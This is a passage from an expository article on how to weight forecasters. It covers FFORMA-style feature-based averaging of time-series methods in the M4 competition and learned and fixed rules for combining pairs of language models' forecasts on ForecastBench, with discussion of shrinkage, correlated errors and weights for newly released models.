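Weighting people by their predictions about others avoids the problem because it gives the most weight to those who know they are in the minority. But on a single question, it can't distinguish a well-informed dissenter from a stubborn one. The skewness formula partly can, because past outcomes determine the sign of c. That sign was positive in both of Powell and colleagues' datasets, so dissenting minorities there deserved more weight than their share of the group. Since c is the same for every question, it reflects how dissenters usually do and can't identify the questions on which they are wrong.

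Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that measuring closeness to the crowd may miss accurate people with unusual views, and recommend using it alongside other measures. In their regressions, the most accurate people were close to the crowd but gave more extreme first forecasts, which helps separate good forecasters from people who just copy the average.

Shared errors are most likely when forecasters talk to each other before answering, or when they are computer models trained on similar data with similar methods. Wang and colleagues advise caution in both cases. A model that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the pool would get a high score for agreeing with the others, while a more accurate model trained on different data could get the lowest score.

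## Learned weights for pools of machine forecasters

Most human forecasters leave large gaps in their records. A program can answer every question, so a pool of programs can have a score for every forecaster on every question.

An analyst can also build a track record for a statistical program after the fact, because its formula contains no information about later years. For example, the analyst can cut off a series of monthly sales at 2010, run the formula on the earlier data, and score its forecasts against the later sales. This doesn't work for language models, because their training text may include the answers.

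### Weights from the features of a time series

In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 time series, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly, while the organizers withheld the final values. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) describe the method that came second in *FFORMA*. The method, feature-based forecast model averaging, calculates a separate set of weights for each series.

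*An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) sets out the steps. The analyst holds back the end of every series and measures 42 features of the rest, such as trend, seasonality and curvature. A common way to measure seasonality is to split a series into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder, and then calculate

seasonality = 1 − variance of the remainder / variance of (seasonal pattern + remainder)

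If the remainder has a variance of 1 and the two parts together have a variance of 10, the seasonality is 0.9. A series with no seasonal pattern scores close to 0.

Nine standard methods then forecast the part that the analyst held back. They range from repeating the last value to ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and errors. The analyst records every method's error on every series and trains a model to turn a series's features into nine weights that add up to 1. The model is a set of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. To forecast a new series, the analyst measures its features, gets the weights from the trees, and averages the nine forecasts with those weights.

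Suppose there are only three methods: one that repeats last year's seasonal pattern, one that extends the trend, and one that repeats the last value. For monthly gas consumption, the trees might assign them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, respectively. For a share price, which has no seasons, the weights might be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. These weights are specific to the question, but setting them requires the methods' track records only on series with similar features, not on the series itself.

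Nebbione and colleagues' network tried to do something similar for people with 101 resolved questions, whereas FFORMA had 100,000 series. If it takes about 400 questions to tell two forecasters apart, as in the earlier example, 100,000 series are enough to do so for each of 250 kinds of series. The real number is lower because one recession can affect thousands of economic series at once.

### FFORMA against equal weights and against one method

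The competition's overall score averages two error measures, each divided by the error of a simple benchmark, so lower is better. FFORMA scored 14% lower than a plain average of the same nine methods, according to Ankile and Krange (2022) in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*.

This gain is much larger than any from weighting economists, probably because the nine methods differ so much from one another. A method that ignores seasons will forecast gas consumption badly, but a plain average still includes it. The economists in the Bloomberg survey had similar data and methods, so none was obviously unsuited to a particular variable.

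*FFORMPP* (2019) predicts each method's error on a series from the series's features, then either picks the method with the lowest predicted error or takes the median forecast of the few methods with the lowest predicted errors, so its results can be used to compare choosing one method with combining several. The table shows the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's error by the typical error of a simple repeat-the-past forecast on the earlier part of the series. Lower is better.

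| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition winner | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| FFORMA | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.54 |
| FFORMPP, median of the four best | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.57 |
| FFORMPP, single best method | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.75 |

Both FFORMPP rows use the same predictions, so the 10% gap between them comes entirely from averaging. Even with 100,000 series to learn from, the features aren't enough to predict which method will be best on a particular series. They are good enough to narrow the choice to four methods, and FFORMA's graded weights then improve on a median by only about 2%.

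### What later work found

*FFORMPP* also lists two later methods that learn weights from features. One of them, FUMA, has an overall error of 1.47, compared with 1.54 for FFORMA, but FUMA has no scores for the weekly, daily and hourly series, and the daily ones are hard. On the yearly, quarterly and monthly series alone, FFORMA's average error, weighted by the number of series of each kind, is also 1.47.

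The other method, from *Forecasting with time series imaging* (2019), replaces the 42 hand-made features with ones that a program extracts from pictures of the series. It scored 1.57, so hand-made features don't seem to be essential. This matters because, as *FRANS* (2022) points out, FFORMA's designers had series from M4 and an earlier competition in mind, and its features may suit other data less well.

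FFORMA also has a weakness in how it learns. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) describes the quantity that the training minimizes, which is the sum over all series and methods of

weight of the method, given the series's features × error of the method on the series

The formula ignores errors that cancel. If one method is 10 too high and another is 12 too low, their plain average is only 1 too low. But the formula scores equal weights as 11, so the first method alone scores better. A 2022 extension of FFORMA replaced its features with measures of how much the methods' forecasts differ. Ankile and Krange report a significant improvement on FFORMA using automatic features and a more diverse pool of methods.

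FFORMA was entered in the M4 competition before the outcomes were public. Researchers in later studies could try several designs on those outcomes and report the one that did best, so small improvements on FFORMA's score are hard to interpret.

### Two rules for pairs of language models

Language models are tested on questions more like those in the Good Judgment Project. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives them new questions every two weeks. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so models can't have learned them in training (Karger et al.).

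Peng and colleagues' September 2026 study of weaker models uses these data. It covers forecasts on 22,162 yes/no items from 30 rounds between July 2024 and June 2026. Some items come from combination questions, which might ask whether it will rain in both of two cities, or in the first but not the second. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Peng and colleagues asked whether pairs of weaker models could beat the strongest model in each of 16 groups. The models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same items.

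They tested two learned rules. The first is a weighted sum of probabilities, capped at 1:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The second is a weighted sum of log-odds:

log-odds of P = w₁ × log-odds of p₁ + w₂ × log-odds of p₂

The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to add up to 1. Peng and colleagues chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on a random half of the items and tested them on the other half. They also tested seven fixed rules, including the plain average. The table shows how often each rule matched or beat the strongest model.

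| Rule | Groups with a successful pair (of 16) | Successful pairs (of 1,121) | Pairs that beat both their members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 8 | 7% | 91% |
| Plain average | 8 | 6% | 66% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 8 | 5% | 61% |
| Precision rule | 10 | 4% | 59% |

The second column overstates how well every rule performs, because Peng and colleagues used the test items to pick the best pair in each group. The learned weights on probabilities do much better than the other rules in the third column, which doesn't have this problem.

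Both learned rules give each model in a pair a fixed weight across all questions, much like past-accuracy weights. Of the rules in the table, only the precision rule varies its weights by question. It weights a forecast p by 1/(p(1 − p)), so forecasts near 0 or 1 count for more, and it softens the weights when the two forecasts are more than 0.4 apart. If one model says 0.9 and the other 0.6, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the aggregate is 0.82. The precision rule needs no past data, but it produced fewer successful pairs than the plain average. Confidence seems to be as weak a guide to accuracy for these models as it was for people.

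### Most of the gain may come from shrinking the forecasts

Much of the advantage of the learned weights on probabilities probably comes from lowering the forecasts rather than from favoring the better model. In the five groups where pairing helped most, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so the rule multiplies a typical forecast by about 0.7 and moves every aggregate toward "no".

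The clearest case is a group of eight models on finance questions. The strongest single model, Claude 3 Opus, had a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 0.5. The best pair scored 0.201, with a weight of 0.54 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero on the other model. The pair's forecast is therefore Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probability multiplied by 0.54, which can never exceed 54%.

Such a crude correction can help a lot if most events don't happen. Suppose 30% of events happen and a model always forecasts 0.5. Multiplying its forecasts by 0.6 gives 0.3, which lowers its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Combination questions may partly explain why the correction helps, because when a question covers all four combinations of two events, exactly one of the four resolves yes.

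The log-odds rule can't make this correction. A forecast of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the weights are. In the same finance group, the best log-odds pair had weights of 0.18 and 0.11, which turn a shared forecast of 0.9 into 0.65 and a shared forecast of 0.1 into 0.35. The rule could only pull forecasts toward 0.5, and it scored 0.246.

Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain their results. They adjusted each weaker model separately, with a method that can shift forecasts toward "no" as well as make them more or less extreme. The best adjusted model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, which suggests that combining models adds something beyond recalibration. The comparison favours pairs, though, because each group had about 70 pairs and only about 12 weaker models, so a pair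 was more likely to do well by chance. Peng and colleagues also left the strongest model unadjusted, although shrinking its forecasts might have improved them as well.

In seven other groups, made up mostly of newer models, the best pair's weights add up to almost exactly 1. Their forecasts needed no shrinking, so the weights are a better measure of which model to trust. Some of the gains over the strongest single model were very small. In one group, the best log-odds pair scored 0.118 against the strongest model's 0.120, with a margin of error of about 0.01.

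Adding more models didn't help much. The learned weights on probabilities succeeded in 12 groups with three models in the pool, up from 11, and in 11 groups with four or five.

The random split is another limitation. Related items can fall on both sides of it, and the weights were never tested on later months. This leak is much less serious than the one in Nebbione and colleagues' network, because two weights per pair leave little room to memorize answers. But a share of "yes" answers that was similar in both halves may be different next year.

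### Whether the weights should depend on the subject

Peng and colleagues also fitted separate weights for politics and finance, this time keeping all items from one question on the same side of the split.

| Subject | Groups with a successful pair | Successful pairs | Sum of the best pair's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 8 of 12 | 22% | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Finance | 9 of 9 | 82% | 0.54 to 0.82 |

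The learned weights on probabilities clearly differ between subjects, but mainly in how far they shrink the forecasts. Applying one correction per subject to an equal-weight average could give most of the benefit of separate weights. Peng and colleagues didn't test the overall weights on the finance and politics items, so their results can't show whether separate weights for each subject do better.

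Weights need to change only when the order of the models or the gaps between them change. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it tested scored better on politics than on economics. That difference in difficulty alone is no reason to change the models' relative weights.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles to the prompt improved models' forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, for example because the models relied too heavily on rumours. A weight therefore applies to a model with a particular setup, and the model's past accuracy without news may be a poor guide to its accuracy with news.

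### Dataset questions and market questions

ForecastBench has two types of question. Programs generate dataset questions from regularly updated sources, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. The benchmark scores the two separately on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

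Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Higher is better, and always saying 0.5 scores 50. The scores also include an adjustment for difficulty, because forecasters answer different sets of questions.

Skill does not seem to transfer perfectly between dataset questions and market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. On market questions, only a system from Cassi AI and one anonymous submission did so.

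This is weak evidence that ranks differ between the two types, because new systems appear on the market leaderboard only after 50 days, and some of the 17 may later rank just as high there. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the confidence intervals overlap a lot and that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024. Its post doesn't give the correlation between systems' ranks on the two types, which someone setting weights would need.

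There is good reason to expect the ranks to differ, because market questions come with a strong hint. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that models on its main leaderboard receive the current market forecast. Dominus (2026), in the forum post *The Copier Line*, compared runs of the benchmark's own models on the same questions with and without this forecast. The median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Submitting the market forecast unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market forecast.

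A market score therefore depends heavily on how well a system uses a price set by others, while a dataset score depends on reading a data series. Weights learned from dataset questions could easily be wrong for market questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as the price of a commodity on a given date. If so, a weighting scheme would do better to split questions by content than by source.

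Peng and colleagues kept only the version of each model that had answered the most items. Versions differ in the information they received, so a high weight may also partly reflect access to market prices.

### Models that make the same mistakes

As with the economists, weighting can improve accuracy only slightly when forecasters' errors are highly correlated. Models that copy the same market price are an extreme case, because averaging their forecasts returns that price. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

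Models can also agree without seeing a price. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work for the forecasting company Mantic, tested five models on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best division took two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

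They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could stand in for the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so weights based only on past accuracy would have undervalued it.

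A loss of 1.7 points is small, about the difference between giving the correct answer 80% and giving it 81%. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. Their ranking of the models' contributions is plausible, but it needs an out-of-sample test.

Learned rules can also use disagreement between models as information. Peng and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Igor Douven in which a logistic regression and a neural network combined forecasts from 15 language models. Both beat every individual model and the standard averages, and disagreement among the models was an important source of the improvement.

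When all the forecasts are repeated runs of one system, there is no better forecaster to weight more heavily. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the median of ten runs, and their average without the highest and lowest, did about as well as the plain average. A program that investigated the runs' disagreements and tried to resolve them did better. It could bring in new evidence, which reweighting cannot do.

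The same probably applies to pools of different models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that letting models discuss a question improved accuracy when the models were different, but not when they were copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also kept them from simply agreeing with each other.

### When a model is replaced

A complete record gives much more precise estimates of skill. Dominus notes that 39 superforecasters took part in ForecastBench once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Some AI systems have up to 3,076. If the score difference between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, as in the earlier examples, the standard error of their average difference is 0.026 after 57 questions and 0.004 after 3,076. A true gap of 0.02 would be too small to detect after 57 questions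 but clear after 3,076, even if related questions make the real precision somewhat lower.

Companies replace their models often, and a new model starts with no record. Peng and colleagues began with 91 model families, but only 70 belonged to a group with 1,000 items in common, and only 22 to a group with 4,000. Models that were never in use at the same time share few questions, however many each has answered.

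Old questions can't fill the gap, because a new model may have learned the answers in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 past questions and flagged 27% as probably leaked because all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. The true share could be lower, since some of those questions may just have been easy, or higher, since the test would miss leaks that made the models only slightly more confident.

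A model's weight can be based only on questions that have resolved since its release, and most of those have short deadlines. ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines up to ten years away, but a model will usually be out of use long before those resolve. The model's weight on long-range questions therefore has to come from its record on short-range ones. Among Tetlock's experts, short-range accuracy was only moderately correlated with long-range accuracy.

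A new model could start with its predecessor's weight and move away from it as its own questions resolve. That would work if a company's successive models have similar strengths and biases. However, the newer groups in Peng and colleagues' data needed none of the shrinking that helped the older ones, so an inherited weight of 0.7 would have needlessly pulled good forecasts toward "no". Inheriting the relative weights but making them add up to 1 is safer until there is enough evidence to correct the new model's bias.
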